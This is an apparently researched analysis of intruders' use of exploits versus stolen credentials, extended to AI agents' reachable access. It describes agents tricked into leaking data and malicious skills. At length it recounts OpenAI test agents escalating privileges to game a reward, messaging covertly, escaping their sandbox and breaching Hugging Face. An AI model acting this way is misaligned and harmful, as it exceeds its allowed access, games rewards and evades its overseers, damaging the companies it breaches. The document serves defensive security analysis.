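Differences in reliability compound over a long path. Suppose an intruder needs five steps to reach a customer database, and the attempt fails if any step fails. If each step is a login that works 95% of the time, the chance of completing all five is 0.95^5, or about 77%. If each step is an exploit that works 70% of the time, the chance is about 17%.

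Alarms widen the gap. Suppose that each login has a 2% chance of raising an alarm that ends the intrusion, and each exploit a 10% chance:

| Path | Completes all five steps, ignoring alarms | Completes them without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Five logins | 77% | 70% |
| One exploit, then four logins | 57% | 47% |
| Five exploits | 17% | 10% |

The middle row resembles many real intrusions, in which the intruder uses an exploit to get into the first machine and credentials to get into the rest. An intruder who starts without a password can't use the approach in the top row.

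All these numbers are invented. The real rates are unknown, partly because investigators mostly see intrusions that at least partly succeeded and rarely learn how many attempts failed. The rates also differ by target. An exploit for an old flaw might almost always work in a factory that hasn't updated its machines in ten years, and a stolen password might almost never work at a company where every login needs a hardware key.

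The calculation also treats the steps as independent, which they often aren't. If a company has fixed a flaw on one server, it has probably fixed it on the others, so an exploit that fails once is likely to fail again. Similarly, a domain administrator's password that works on one server will probably work on the next.

### Why exploits dominate at the edge

An intruder on the internet usually has no account at the target company, so they can't simply log in. But some of the company's devices have to accept connections from anyone. A VPN gateway, for example, can't identify employees until they log in. If the software that handles messages before login has a flaw, anyone on the internet can try to exploit it.

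An intruder can also spread the work of finding such a flaw over many victims. If it takes 1,000 hours to find one in a popular gateway and the exploit works against 500 companies, the intruder spends two hours per victim. A flaw in a program that a single company wrote for its own warehouse would take the full 1,000 hours for one victim. That company may also have left the warehouse password in a script, in which case the intruder doesn't need the flaw.

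Updates often come too late to help. Mandiant reports that the average time between the release of a fix and the first exploitation of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to an estimated minus seven days in 2025, meaning that exploitation began, on average, before a fix was released. A few flaws that intruders exploited secretly for a year or more could pull this average down a lot, so intruders may not have had a week's head start on most flaws. Owners also tend to update these devices slowly because an update can interrupt everyone's connection. Intruders can therefore keep exploiting flaws that the maker fixed long ago.

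After compromising a first device, an intruder can weigh each further exploit against logging in with a stolen identity. The device may hold passwords or carry other people's logins, and its traffic comes from an address the network trusts.

### Where stolen identities work less well

Inside a network, as at its edge, an exploit is less likely to be detected on routers, firewalls and other appliances without monitoring software. Even on these devices, intruders don't need an exploit for every step. UNC5807, the espionage group that picked passwords out of network traffic, entered through flaws in exposed devices but then relied mainly on the devices' built-in functions. It switched on remote logins and created its own administrator accounts, which gave it identities that the devices accepted.

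Virtualisation hosts also attract intruders, because one successful exploit against a host can give as much access as dozens of stolen passwords. A virtualisation host is a physical machine that runs many virtual ones, each of which behaves like a separate computer. Whoever controls the host can copy the virtual machines' disks without logging in to any of them, and monitoring software inside those machines doesn't detect the copying.

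Many companies make the exploit unnecessary, however, by letting administrators log in to the hosts with their ordinary Windows domain accounts. An intruder who has taken over the domain can grant themselves control of the hosts too. Mandiant recommends separating the hosts from the domain and giving them their own administrator accounts. An intruder with a stolen domain password would then still need one of the separate credentials or a flaw in the host's software.

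On a well-segmented network, firewalls allow only the connections that people need. An intruder on Marta's laptop can't use a correct password for the payroll server if the laptop can't reach the server's login service. The intruder has to take over a machine that is allowed to connect, or find a flaw in a system that both the laptop and the server can reach. UNC1549, a suspected Iranian espionage group, faced a similar barrier at one of Mandiant's clients. It used stolen credentials to log in to a virtual desktop that the client had set up for a supplier. The desktop restricted which programs could run, and the group had to get around those restrictions before it could move into the client's network. Mandiant doesn't say whether the group used an exploit or a configuration mistake.

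Isolated systems, such as the controls of some power plants, may have no connection to the office network. An intruder can't reach them with office passwords or an exploit that needs a network connection, and may need a USB stick or a person on site instead. Mandiant recorded intruders moving by removable media in 0.5% of its 2025 investigations, about two cases, though few of its clients may have isolated systems.

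### UNC6201

UNC6201, a suspected Chinese espionage group, used both exploits and identities in the same campaign. Mandiant found the group's BRICKSTORM malware, which gives it remote control of a device, on unmonitored network appliances from several manufacturers. The group then logged in to servers running VMware virtualisation software with valid credentials that it had probably captured on a compromised appliance.

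From there the group copied whole virtual machines, including domain controllers, password vaults and the servers that log employees in to other services. It left the copies switched off so that their installed security software never ran, and read the data and credentials from their disks. The group then used the access it had gained to read the mailboxes of developers, system administrators and people whose work interested the Chinese government.

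This part of the campaign fits the comparison of exploits and credentials well. The group did its riskiest work on unmonitored devices and used credentials where a login would look like routine administration. One copied vault could also hold more credentials than the group could have collected from many servers.

Mandiant can't say for certain how the group usually got in. The intrusions lasted 393 days on average, but many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so the evidence of entry was often gone before anyone investigated. The group is known to target internet-facing appliances, so it probably used an exploit.

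Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues (2026) later reported in *From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT* that UNC6201 had also exploited a previously unknown flaw to move between systems since at least mid-2024. The flaw was itself a login, a fixed administrator account that Dell had built into RecoverPoint for Virtual Machines, a product that protects virtual machines against data loss. Anyone who knew this "hardcoded credential", as Dell's warning called it (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026), could take full control of the appliance.

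This was an exploit because Dell had to fix its product, but it was also the use of an identity because the appliance checked the password and accepted it. An investigator could reasonably record it as either, so incident counts that separate the two routes depend partly on how investigators classify cases like this.

The case also suggests that the counts miss some exploits. Mandiant's technique figures for 2025 include no instance of intruders exploiting one internal machine from another, although UNC6201 had been using this exploit since at least mid-2024. Mandiant may have recorded the step under another label or discovered it too late for that year's figures. The true number was probably above zero but still far below the number of remote logins.

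The group could also get past network segmentation without another exploit. Ukhanov and colleagues found that it had added temporary network connections to existing virtual machines and used them to reach other internal systems and cloud services. A company that separates its networks with virtual equipment therefore depends on the security of the hosts that run that equipment.

### What AI changes about the cost

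AI models are reducing the effort needed to prepare exploits, which the comparison so far has assumed is high. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sets them contained exercises in which they must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts.

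These exercises test skills one at a time. To see whether models could combine them, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI tells the model to attack and starts it inside the network, so the test covers only what an intruder does after getting in.

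| Model | Date of AISI's report | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |

In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. With only ten attempts per version, the rise from three completions to six could be due to chance. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version also completed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had never finished it because it got stuck in the part that resembles an office network.

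The results also show how much reliability matters in a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and any failure ended the attempt, a model would have to succeed at each step about 96% of the time to finish three attempts in ten, and about 98% of the time to finish six in ten. Real steps aren't equally hard, and a model can often try again, but a small improvement per step can still double the number of completed attacks.

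AISI's figures probably understate what the models could do with more computing time. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, and the models were still improving near that limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) included the network simulation in a wider comparison and found that newer models generally make better use of large computing budgets. An intruder who can pay for more attempts may therefore do better than a test with a fixed budget suggests.

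McFadyen and colleagues write that the simulation's steps include both exploitation and credential theft, as well as lateral movement, exploring the network and working out how unfamiliar programs function. AISI laid out the 32 steps in advance and doesn't publish separate success rates for exploits and stolen credentials. A model that completes every step has shown that it can use both, but this is little evidence of which it would choose on a real network.

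The simulated network also has no defenders, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI says the results show that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but AISI can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This is a serious gap in the evidence on how intruders choose between exploits and identities, because a lower risk of detection is one of the main reasons to log in with a stolen password. AISI is building simulations with active monitoring and response.

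### Will cheaper exploits replace stolen credentials?

One argument that exploits will replace stolen logins is that intruders can try more of them if they take less work to produce. In the five-step example, suppose an AI system can prepare three different exploits for every step, each with an independent 70% chance of working. The chance of getting through a step rises to 97%, and the chance of completing all five rises to 87%, which is higher than the 77% for logins. AI could also make it worthwhile to look for flaws in programs that only one company uses, such as the warehouse program that would have taken 1,000 hours. And as companies protect logins better, stolen credentials will work less often.

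But if each exploit attempt still has a 10% chance of raising an alarm that ends the intrusion, the chance of completing all five steps unnoticed is only 43%. With five logins the chance is 70%, even with a single attempt at each. More attempts help a great deal on a network that nobody watches, such as AISI's, but much less on one where somebody responds to alarms.

An intruder could narrow this gap by having an AI system test each exploit on a private copy of the software first. The exploit might then work the first time without causing a crash. If exploits became as reliable and as hard to detect as logins, intruders would choose between them based on how much preparation each takes and how much access it gives.

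Credentials would still have an advantage there, because an intruder who takes over a machine with an exploit also gets whatever credentials it holds. Using them takes almost no extra work, and one of them may open a hundred other machines. The main reason to expect exploits that are easier to develop to increase the use of stolen identities is that more successful entries give intruders more machines to take credentials from.

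AI can also make credentials easier to harvest. Mandiant describes QUIETVAULT, a program that steals credentials from developers' machines. If it finds an AI command-line tool there, it gives the tool a ready-made prompt to search for configuration files. It then tries to collect GitHub and npm tokens. *AI Agents Are Accelerating Cyberattacks. Is Your Defense Ready?* (Vakulov, 2026) describes AI agents that steal credentials and exploit flaws sooner after they are discovered. This is a trade magazine article, and it doesn't measure how often either happens.

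Recent history gives the second argument some support. Intruders began exploiting newly found flaws much sooner in 2025 than in 2018, yet Mandiant's investigators still rarely saw them use exploits to widen their access. This is an imperfect test, because the speed-up concerned only new flaws, many of them at the network edge, and most of it came before models could do what Mythos Preview does. Incident records covering 2026 and later will provide a better test.

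Both arguments can hold, in different places. On an ordinary office network full of saved logins, an intruder who could easily get exploits would still have little reason to ignore the passwords. Intruders are more likely to switch from credentials to exploits on virtualisation hosts with separate accounts, behind strict firewalls, and at companies that have removed most of the credentials they could find.

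## What an AI agent can reach with the credentials it is given

A company that deploys an AI agent gives it some of the logins that an intruder would have to steal. The possible harm depends on how the agent gets its authority and which other credentials it can find using that access.

### Four ways to give an agent authority

Suppose Marta wants an agent to check invoices against orders. The quickest way is to install one on her laptop and run it in her own session. The agent can then read her files and run commands with her permissions, as coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor often do for programmers. Windows enforces Marta's permissions but usually can't distinguish her actions from the agent's. Any tighter limit requires a separate control, such as a setting that makes the agent ask before it runs a command.

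The IT department could instead create a service account for the agent, a machine identity whose rights can be much narrower than Marta's. The agent's actions then appear in the logs under its own name. But if the whole company shares one agent, its account needs access to everything that anyone may ask about. Marta could then ask about a salary file that she can't open herself, and only the agent's own rules would stop it from answering. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a related problem, in which language models make internal data so easy to search that employees find, and can change, sensitive files that old permission mistakes had left open to them.

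Marta could also grant the agent an OAuth token, as she did with the expenses application, but many agents use hard-coded credentials instead. The Hacker News' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Rules of Lateral Movement* (2026) cites research by Token Security, an identity security vendor, showing that AI chatbots used hard-coded credentials for 51% of their actions in outside services. Such a credential is stored in the agent's configuration and often carries all the rights of the account behind it. Token Security also found that 65% of these agents had not been used since they were created, though their credentials may still be valid.

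An agent can also act through a tool that has its own credentials. Many such tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to other programs. For example, when an agent asks for the status of an order, the tool logs in to the order database with a password that the agent can't read. The agent can't leak that password, but it can do anything the tool allows. It gets nearly all of the password's access if the tool runs any database command, but little if the tool only looks up one order at a time. A flaw in the tool may also expose the credential. In one test, Mandiant exploited such a flaw and recovered the key an agent used to look up sensitive service tickets.

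One agent can combine all of these sources of access. A coding agent might run in a programmer's session, hold a GitHub token and call a tool that queries a test database. It can then do anything that any of the three allows.

### What the agent can skip

An agent in Marta's session starts roughly where the invented intruder was after she opened the attachment:

| Stage | The invented intruder | An agent in Marta's session |
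|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Had to trick Marta into opening a malicious file | Nothing to do, because she installed it |
| Acting as Marta | Ran commands through the malicious program | Runs commands as part of its job |
| Keeping access | Had to hope that nobody removed the program | Nothing to do, because she starts it every morning |
| Finding another credential | Searched her files and found the script | May read the script while looking for invoices |
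| Moving to the file server | Logged in with the script's password | Could log in the same way |
| Taking over the IT manager's account | Copied his credentials from the server's memory | Would have to do the same |
| Avoiding notice | Had to make its activity look like Marta's | Marta and the IT department expect it to be active |

The agent skips the stages where intruders most often need an exploit or a trick, but it has no such advantage in the last steps of the path. Marta never asked it to log in to the file server with a maintenance password, and copying the manager's credentials is not part of checking invoices. But the agent faces the same technical obstacles at those steps as the intruder, who got past them without exploiting a flaw.

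### Calculating reachable access

An agent's reachable access can extend well beyond its own permissions. Anyone who knows where a company's credentials are can work it out:

1. Start with the permissions and credentials that someone has granted the agent.
2. List everything they open.
3. Add every credential that the agent can read there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the larger set, and stop when a round adds no new credential.

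In symbols, let C₀ be the set of credentials granted at the start, and let N(C) be the credentials that can be read in the places C opens. Each round produces Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ ∪ N(Cₙ), and the calculation stops when Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ. The reachable access is everything the final set opens. The calculation always ends, because a company has a limited number of credentials and every round except the last adds at least one.

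Suppose Marta's company has an online shop, and a programmer gives a coding agent a token that only lets it read and edit the repository where the shop's source code is stored. Two years ago, someone saved a deployment key in one of the repository's settings files. Release scripts use this key to update the live shop, so it also gives access to the production database, which holds customers' real orders.

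| Round | Newest credential | What it opens | New credentials readable there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repository token | The shop's source code | The deployment key |
| 2 | Deployment key | The production database | The password for a courier's booking service |
| 3 | Courier password | The company's courier account | None, so the calculation stops |

The programmer granted access to one repository, but the agent's reachable access includes every customer's address. If the company cancels the old deployment key and keeps its replacement out of the repository, the calculation stops after the first round, even though the agent and its token are unchanged.

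The list in step 3 is incomplete if it includes only credentials that the agent can read. Suppose the company moves the deployment key to a vault, and a build service fetches it to run the release script. The agent can no longer read the key, but it can influence how the build service uses the key by editing the script. The agent can therefore still reach the database unless someone has to approve the edit before the script runs.

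The result is an upper limit, because it assumes that the agent notices every credential and tries it everywhere. It also depends on a complete inventory, since a forgotten password makes the calculated reach too small. Ignoring a firewall makes it too large. Some combinations of credentials also give more access than the same credentials used separately. If one agent can read an encrypted key file and another can read its passphrase, they can use the key only by working together.

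Small cases of this kind may already occur. An unverified post on OpenAI's forum, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, describes a coding agent that used up its allowance and carried on with a paid key from its working directory, costing about $453 in one day.

### From intruders to agents

The argument that carries the findings about intruders over to agents has two premises and a conclusion:

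1. Inside a network, intruders widen their access mostly by using identities that the systems accept.
2. Agents start with such identities, and can often read others.
3. An agent's skill at exploits therefore need not limit the harm it can do.

The incident records support the first premise well for movement between machines, but only partly for gaining higher privileges. In Mandiant's figures, exploits are the most common way intruders first get in, but this doesn't weaken the argument, because an agent already has access.

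The argument needs the first premise to establish only that ordinary networks contain chains of credentials that lead to something valuable, whether or not agents would share intruders' preference for passwords. The intrusions show that many networks contain such chains. They don't show how many, since Mandiant investigates networks where something has already gone badly wrong, and these may contain more such chains than the average network.

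The first half of the second premise is true of any agent that can act in other systems. The evidence for "often" in the second half is weaker. Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) examined 14 popular AI tools and found that many store their credentials unencrypted in predictable places in the user's home directory. An agent running in that user's session can normally read those files, including those of other tools. Mandiant reports that the AI projects it assessed frequently lacked basic measures such as an inventory of their components. Both companies sell security services, and neither gives the share of agents that can read a credential nobody meant them to have.

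IT Masters Mag's *Hackers usan AI Claude para ciberataques* reports that an attacker went from one stolen developer token to full administrative control in less than three hours. The case comes from Anthropic's September 2026 account of how criminals misuse its Claude models. Coding agents commonly hold tokens of this kind. It's unclear whether the attacker also needed an exploit.

An agent's skill at exploits does not necessarily limit the harm it can do. A model that fails every AISI exercise could still delete a database if it has the password. It would have to recognise the credential and work out what it opens, but that takes much less skill than finding a flaw in a program. Tests of exploit skill therefore measure only part of the harm an agent could do, and the rest depends more on the company that deploys the agent than on the model.

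### Agents under someone else's direction

Mandiant's statistics cover intruders who wanted to spread through their victims' networks. An agent that checks invoices has no such aim, so the statistics can't be used to estimate how often an agent would look for credentials. But an attacker can give it that aim. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone else, and KELA (2026), a threat intelligence company, applies the term to agents that attackers mislead by presenting a harmful goal as a routine task.

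Mandiant's testers got a client's internal AI assistant to copy sensitive internal repositories to a GitHub account they controlled. The assistant managed code repositories and the automated systems that build and release software. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* reports that the testers convinced the assistant it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it a token for their account. The client's restrictions on outside websites didn't prevent the copying, because GitHub was on the approved list.

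The testers needed to be able to talk to the assistant, but they needed no credential for the repositories. The assistant read the code with its own permissions, and the testers supplied only a token for the place where the copies went. Every system involved could check its credentials correctly and still let the code out. One success in one assessment doesn't show how often such a trick works, but it does show that someone who can talk to an assistant can use the trick to get a company's source code.

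Other tests by Mandiant had similar results. In one, an agent's access let the testers obtain data that should have been available only from a company device. In another, the testers used a permissions flaw in a client's application to plant a lasting instruction in a user's profile. The agent then emailed the testers private data whenever that user logged in. The flaw only let the testers edit the profile, and they got the data through the agent's own access.

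A real attacker has obtained a credential from an agent just as directly. In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine and had put its control page on the internet behind a Google login (METR, 2026). The page was written with AI, and a flaw in it silently switched off the login, so anyone could use the page for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found it by searching newly registered websites for signs of AI agents. The attacker asked an agent for the key it used to call its language model, and the agent handed it over.

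The attacker also added an SSH key to keep access to the machine, then used up the $600,000 in credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. A flaw had given the attacker access to the control page, but after that the attacker only had to ask the agent for its key, because the agent could read the key and would answer a stranger.

A thief who has an agent's credentials can use them without the agent. Biometric Update reports that Google has found criminals now search the configuration files of AI development tools for keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a group that collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. KELA counted more than 49,700 working session cookies for AI platforms on criminal markets. Some buyers may want only free use of a model, but if the owner has connected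 a mailbox or a code repository to the AI service, the cookie may give access to those too.

### Agents on a machine that an intruder already controls

QUIETVAULT is a credential-stealing program that has its victims' own AI tools search their machines. It uploads what it finds to a public GitHub repository, according to Splunk's *Analytics Story*, and Mandiant reports that Google's researchers have seen it in real operations.

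The QUIETVAULT malware already runs with the developer's permissions, so it could open the same files without the AI tool. The tool makes the search more thorough, because a language model can recognise a password in a page of notes that a program looking for fixed patterns would miss. The search may also attract less attention, since coding assistants routinely read through files.

Elastic's investigators found people using AI applications in a similar way during intrusions between April and September 2026. On a Windows computer, an attacker who had connected remotely used Claude Code to prepare tools and reach an outside server over a hidden connection. DQ Channels reports that on a Mac, a command run through the ChatGPT desktop application read an internal document about the company's infrastructure and then extracted the user's saved passwords. An intruder can learn from such a document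 which systems exist and may be able to log in to them with the passwords, so this one command covered much of a round in the reachable-access calculation.

Help Net Security stresses that the attackers already had access in both cases, and that neither case shows a flaw in the AI applications or a compromise of the companies that make them. As with QUIETVAULT, the intruders could have done the same things with other programs, but using the AI applications helped them avoid notice. Mike Nichols, who runs Elastic's security business, says that when an attacker controls an agent, "its activity looks exactly like the employee who installed it".

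An attacker can also direct an agent remotely through an add-on that its owner installs. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) describes malicious add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. The skills looked useful but installed malware, including programs that steal credentials. A skill can combine instructions for the agent with code that uses the agent's existing permissions, so an owner who gave the agent access to a mailbox may also have given the skill's author access. The figure in the title is the number of malicious skills that researchers at the security company Acronis identified, not the number of people who installed them.

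### Narrow permissions, logs and intent

METR's case is also the best evidence that narrow access limits harm. METR keeps keys to public models separate from keys to unreleased ones, and the researcher had no access to anything in its two most sensitive categories. The attacker could therefore spend a lot of someone else's credit but, as far as METR can tell, saw no sensitive information. If the same machine had held a key to an unreleased model, the attacker could have done far more damage by asking the same agent the same question.

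An agent with narrow access can still do harm within those limits. Even if the shop's repository contained no key, an agent with permission to edit it could add code that sends customers' card numbers elsewhere, and if nobody reviewed the change, the company would publish it. Reachable access covers only what an agent can open, so it has to be considered together with what the agent may do there.

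Companies can also log what an agent does, and someone may stop it if the log shows something unusual. But an agent's ordinary work can look alarming. On one Mac, Elastic recorded commands run under Claude Code that logged in to a temporary outside address, collected data about an application, opened a tunnel to the internet and installed a program that would start by itself. Both a programmer testing a website and an intruder might need to do all of this. According to DQ Channels, a company may get more alerts than it can handle if it blocks every unusual action, but may miss an attack if it trusts every approved application.

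For three weeks, METR's staff could in principle have seen the misuse, but they were used to enormous numbers of requests and to error messages about usage limits, many of them spurious. Nobody was paying for the credits, so no bill or spending limit drew attention to them, and the internal dashboard didn't show all users the requests the provider had refused. Logging didn't prevent the theft, but the logs were enough to reconstruct it afterwards.

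Agents can also do damage faster than people read logs. Help Net Security mentions an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop, with no attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 requests in under an hour. The requests cost about $50,000 and disrupted the company's transactions. An automatic spending limit could have stopped the agent within minutes, but an administrator who checked the log the next morning would have been too late to prevent the loss.

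None of this is evidence that an agent intends to misuse its access. The IT manager at Marta's company can read everyone's mail, but nobody concludes that he does. Reachable access measures how much harm could follow from a mistake, a takeover or a bad decision by the agent itself. The probability of these events has to be estimated from tests and from records of what agents have done, since an agent with enormous reach may work for years without causing harm.

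### When skill at exploits matters again

If the coding agent can read a deployment key and nothing outside the agent stops it from using the key, whoever directs the agent can reach the customer database. They don't need to find a flaw to exploit, so replacing the model with one that is worse at exploiting flaws would not make the database safer.

Credentials alone don't get an agent far when the chain of credentials ends before anything valuable. If the repository contains no key and a person reviews every change, or if the database accepts only logins that an employee confirms on a separate device, the agent or whoever directs it must exploit a flaw to get further. Access then depends on skill at exploiting flaws, so a more capable model is more dangerous with the same permissions. The OpenAI models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 first had to exploit an unknown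 flaw to leave a closed research environment, and harvested credentials only after they were out, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach*.

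## What AI agents have done with credentials they held or found

In July 2026, AI agents spread through the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any outsider directing them. The agents ran on models that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI's agents had used other people's credentials before. OpenAI's August technical report also describes incidents from May and June, and in some of them the agents did not need to exploit a software flaw.

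### Ordinary tasks in training

On 13 May 2026, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't open. The run had internet access through a web service that OpenAI controlled. When public searches failed, the agent reasoned that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face, and searched its website with a user token that somebody had already exposed online. OpenAI doesn't report whose token it was or whether the agent found the file.

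The agent on 13 May had only searched with a stranger's token, but on 26 May agents in another workload found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository. One agent then used a token to set up a web relay (a small program that fetches pages on request) on Hugging Face's servers. The agents used the relay to search Google for a file they were missing.

Another agent used rights that OpenAI had given it by accident. Its task was to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post's "updated" time read noon on a particular day, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings and found that its browser ran with full administrator rights. It used them to give itself the same rights outside the browser, then changed the time directly, a result that the training process rewarded.

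The protein task and the social media task had nothing to do with hacking. In both, the agent had no normal way to finish, and it kept looking until it found a token or permission that worked. OpenAI's later review found that such out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs for the model that led the July breach. Rewards like the one for the social media task may have encouraged it.

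### A shared login at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents installed software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran inside its research environment. Many of them used the same login, which OpenAI had granted them to install software. In May they began leaving notes for one another in the store, which required no access beyond that login.

On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test combined the shared login with a previously unknown flaw in the way Artifactory renewed tokens, and received an administrator's token. They used it to create two administrator accounts, and later ran commands on the service. The flaw raised the agents' rights, but they needed the login to exploit it, so getting the token, like the use of Dell's built-in password, was both an exploit and the use of a credential.

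A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test but advised that the run didn't have to stop. The agents kept their access until 5 July, when OpenAI took the store offline after their traffic made it unavailable. OpenAI then rebuilt the store and stopped giving new research workloads the shared login, so the login played no reported part in what followed.

### The agents in the July test

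OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The relevant test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to exploit to obtain a hidden piece of text called the flag. The instructions allowed no other method.

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and transcripts. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 exchanged messages through the package store, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. OpenAI had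 switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with hacking.

Many of the agents had a task that was probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

### From exposed tokens to Hugging Face's servers

The agents left the test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package store. OpenAI's report gives the later steps with dates, in Coordinated Universal Time:

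| When | What the agents gained | How |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | A machine outside OpenAI, belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal | Exploit, against an application that required no login |
| 9 July | An account at a storage service, used for tools and stolen data | Exposed credential, found in an archive of public text posts |
| 10 July | Access to several users' Hugging Face accounts | Exposed tokens, found in a public dataset |
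| 11 July, 04:38 | Credentials from a production server | Exploit, using an uploaded dataset |
| 11 July, 16:07 | The ability to run commands on a production server | Exploit, using another dataset |
| 11 July, evening | Full control of a machine that ran such servers | The server's own machine identity; no flaw reported |
| Around midnight | Administrator-level view of a cluster, a group of machines managed together | Harvested credential |
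| 12 July | A private file of 731 MB from a user's account | Forged credential |
| 12–13 July | Hugging Face's internal network and four private code repositories | Harvested keys |

The agents wanted Hugging Face accounts because they expected the site to hold material about their test. OpenAI counts 14 valid tokens in the public dataset, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials. Neither explains the difference, but one token with upload access would have been enough for the next step.

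The agent that found the tokens uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's server return its own configuration, which included credentials for the production systems. About eleven and a half hours later, another agent used a second flaw to run commands on a server of the same kind. Agents repeated this exploit on other servers and eventually ran their own code on 41 of them.

From there, the agents relied mostly on access the servers already had. Each server had a machine identity with an access token. On one server, an agent used this identity to take control of the machine the server ran on. It also used a server's token to read a stored secret for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, and that secret gave it access to a list of about 54 destinations. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator access in several clusters.

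One of the harvested keys was for Hugging Face's VPN. The agents used it to connect the machine they had taken over at Modal to Hugging Face's internal network, which got them past the network restrictions around the company's source code. They also copied signing material from the production systems and used it to forge a token that opened the 731 MB file, which belonged to another hacking test. The SolarWinds and Storm-0558 campaigns involved the same kind of forgery on a much larger scale.

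Not every credential gave an agent much more access. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the exploit on another server and obtained temporary credentials for the machine it ran on. Hugging Face's systems let the agent read information about that machine and its own program, but rejected its requests for wider lists and stored secrets.

### One agent's credential, everyone's access

The message board made each credential more dangerous, because an agent that found one could pass it to hundreds of others. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol found a production credential on the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a private dataset. It didn't have to exploit anything itself, because other agents had already done that.

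OpenAI could have correctly worked out what each agent could open on its own and still have greatly underestimated what that agent could reach. Once agents can share what they find, any calculation of reachable access has to start with all the agents' combined credentials.

On 13 July, agents exploited the package store again, stole the key it used to sign tokens and forged an administrator's token. Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found the key material, along with code for forging tokens, in a part of the store that anyone could read without logging in. This let them forge a new administrator's token without repeating the exploit.

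Also on 19 July, agents used a published exploit for a Linux flaw to take control of one of OpenAI's machines. They used credentials taken from OpenAI's research systems to read 956 secrets in the company's cloud vault, including some for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI says none of this contributed to the Hugging Face breach or affected customer data.

### How the breach ended

Hugging Face had people and software looking for intruders, which AISI's simulated networks lacked. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses language models to sort security alerts flagged the intrusion. The company replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

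It's hard to tell how well these defences would have worked against the whole group. A large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The stolen credentials helped to trace the agents to OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

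### Did the agents log in or break in?

The agents both logged in with stolen credentials and broke in through security flaws, but they got into Hugging Face's production systems by breaking in. The popular claim that attackers now log in instead of breaking in is wrong about this step. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) comes closer because it also mentions an exploit, but it leaves out the flaws' role in the production systems when it says that the model "used stolen credentials to gain remote code execution" there.

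The exposed tokens gave the agents ordinary user accounts, from which they could upload datasets. They could run commands on a server only because the software that processed the datasets was flawed. In its disclosure, Hugging Face names two such flaws as the start of the intrusion and doesn't mention user tokens. The agents might have managed without the tokens by registering their own accounts, though Hugging Face rejected some of their attempts because they looked like bots.

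Credentials mattered more once the agents could run code. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that exposed service credentials "did the heavy lifting" from then on. This is right about the clusters, the VPN and the source code, but less accurate about the 41 dataset servers, which the agents reached by repeating an exploit.

The breach therefore broadly resembles the human intrusions in Mandiant's records, since it began with exploits and spread mostly through credentials. But it is one case, and the agents may have learned some of their methods from published accounts of human intrusions, so it adds little evidence about how common that pattern is.

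### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

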